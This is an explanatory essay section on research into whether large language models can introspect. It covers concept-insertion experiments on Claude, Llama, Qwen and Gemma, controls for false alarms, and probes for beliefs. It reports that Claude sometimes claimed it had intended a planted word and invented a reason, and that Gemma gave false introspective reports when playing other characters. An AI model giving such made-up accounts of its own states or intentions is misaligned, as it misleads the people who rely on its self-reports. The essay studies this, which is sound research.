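In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights, so that one feature of an option might count for much more than another. The models then reported these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, nobody could have guessed them from general knowledge, the way Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders guessed what had influenced people's judgments. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been reporting something they had stored about themselves. Similarly, a man who learned years ago that he is stingy can report it without examining how he is choosing now.

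### Reports that the input can explain

Singh and colleagues reexamined two experiments in which models had to predict measurements of their own activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In one, researchers used a pattern in a model's activations to sort sentences into two groups. The sentences described events such as a parent telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". After seeing examples, the model could often tell which group a new sentence belonged to.

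The model could have done this by noticing what the sentences in each group were about. In one version, researchers had found the pattern by looking for differences between good and bad behavior, so the model needed only to judge the behavior. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to find the pattern, the groups no longer matched the meanings of the sentences, and the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group. In another version, a simple program did as well as the model when given only the representations of the input words, before the model had combined them.

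The other experiment is more relevant to self-knowledge, because it concerns something like the model's beliefs. A model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, but the text it is reading gives Rome. Researchers measured how strongly each answer affected the model's activations, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model predict the group. Meta's Llama-3-70B was right 46 percent of the time for the answer it had learned, while a simple program that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues suggest that both may have relied on simple properties of the names, such as how common they are.

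These findings show that the models could have got the same scores without access to their activations, just as a child can pass the self question by remembering that she said "crayons". They don't prove that the models lacked that access.

### Detecting inserted concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to rule out such explanations by changing a model's activations directly. He recorded Claude's activations when he asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. He told the model he might insert a thought into its mind. On some trials he added the pattern to its activations, and on all trials he asked whether it detected an inserted thought.

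In results Lindsey first published in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey inserted it at the best strength and the best point in the model's processing. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an insertion. On successful trials, Opus 4.1 reported the thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own words.

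Opus 4.1 still failed on most trials. Sometimes it said it detected nothing but wrote about the concept anyway, for example by adding that the ocean was calm. Stronger insertions could make it lose track of the question or of its own identity. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the inserted concept.

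Lindsey's experiment doesn't test Carruthers's central claim, because an inserted concept of bread is more like a word or image coming to mind than a belief or a decision. Carruthers accepts that people can introspect words and images. Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant because it concerns intentions. He asked Claude for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but put an unrelated word such as "bread" into its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into its activations before the answer, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason.

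Inserting an unrelated concept, or inserting bread only after the answer, did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to have compared the word with its own earlier activations. Whereas a photograph misled people in the choice blindness experiments, Lindsey misled Claude by changing its internal state and leaving the text the same. This counts against the idea that a model can learn about its intentions only by reading what it has written. The insertions worked best at a different point in Claude's processing than in the first experiment, so Claude may have more than one ability to introspect.

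### What do the models detect?

A model that reports an inserted thought might only be detecting that something is unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model it was obsessed with a certain subject. In results from May 2026, Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B often called this an inserted thought too. When the researchers let the models choose between an inserted thought, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, neither could reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

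This makes the signal look like the one that may lead a monkey to decline a memory test. It responds to the model's internal state, but the model need not represent that state as its own. Still, a person with a song in her head can introspect it without knowing whether she heard it on the radio or just thought of it. Singh and colleagues accept that knowing where a thought came from is different from being aware of it. They criticize only the claim that models have a special capacity to inspect their internal states, and note that Carruthers's interpretive kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve.

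In March, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reported in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models can detect that a concept has been inserted without reliably identifying it. The models often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple", and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. This is more like a vague feeling that the model then interprets, often wrongly, than like Nichols and Stich's copying mechanism, which should get the content right.

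*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, February 2026) found more information about which concept had been inserted. The researchers inserted concepts only while a Qwen model was processing an earlier part of the conversation, then removed the insertion and asked the model about them. They measured the probability that the model would answer "yes", including probabilities calculated from activations partway through its processing. With one set of instructions, they could correctly identify programming, death and truth from these activations at least 86 percent of the time, but never cats or bread. They acknowledge that the inserted concept may have persisted in the model, which would let them identify it even if the model didn't recognize it.

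In the same study, results depended heavily on wording. Without background information, an insertion raised the chance of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. After the model read a document arguing that models can introspect, the chance was 39.9 percent with an insertion and 0.8 percent without. However, the same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect its internal states.

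### Where the ability might come from

Lindsey suggests that models may have learned to report their "thoughts" by learning to model characters. A model that predicts text has to work out what characters are thinking and what they would say about it. It could then apply the same ability to the assistant character it plays. If so, reading others would develop first in models, and their introspection would depend on it, as in mindreading-first accounts of human self-knowledge.

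*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) gives some reason to doubt that learning from human writing is enough, at least for detecting inserted concepts. It reported that a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained only to predict text claimed to detect a concept about 40 percent of the time, whether or not the researchers had inserted one. They also followed another model, OLMo, through its training. It began to distinguish the two cases only after training that compared better and worse responses, not after training to imitate good ones.

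The later training may have taught models to use a signal they already had. The researchers found that in the fully trained Gemma, some parts of the model respond to an insertion and suppress other parts that otherwise make it answer "no". Weakening the model's general tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They also found that the model mostly used different parts to detect an insertion than to name the concept.

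The researchers then varied the role Gemma played. It detected insertions most reliably as the assistant. When they gave the task to the "user", it detected fewer but still raised no false alarms. When they presented the experiment as a conversation between Alice and Bob, or asked for a scene about an AI describing its internal state, it reported insertions that had not happened. Gemma could therefore write a character's introspective reports without basing them on its own state. Being good at portraying minds may make a model's reports about itself more convincing but no more accurate.

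### Looking for the model's own beliefs

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations. They give the model many stories, label each one by what a character believes, and train a simple program called a probe to recover the label from the activations. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain information about the character's belief. Ackerman cites a 2024 paper by Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, as evidence that probes can recover beliefs in this way.

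A probe for the model's "own" belief is harder to interpret. In the story about Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to a drawer without his knowledge, the model's own belief would be that the chocolate is in the drawer. But the chocolate is also there in the story, and the model has to track its location to follow the story, even if it never represents itself as believing anything. The probe may therefore detect the facts of the story as a reader would understand them, together with one belief that the model attributes to Maxi.

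Singh and colleagues make a similar point about sentiment. A model uses its internal states to judge whether a review is positive, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. To find a real self-attribution, researchers could change the activations that the probe identifies, then ask the model where the chocolate is and where it believes the chocolate is. If both answers changed from the drawer to the cupboard, the researchers would probably have changed how the model represents the story. If only the second answer changed, they would have better evidence that the model represents its own beliefs separately from the facts.
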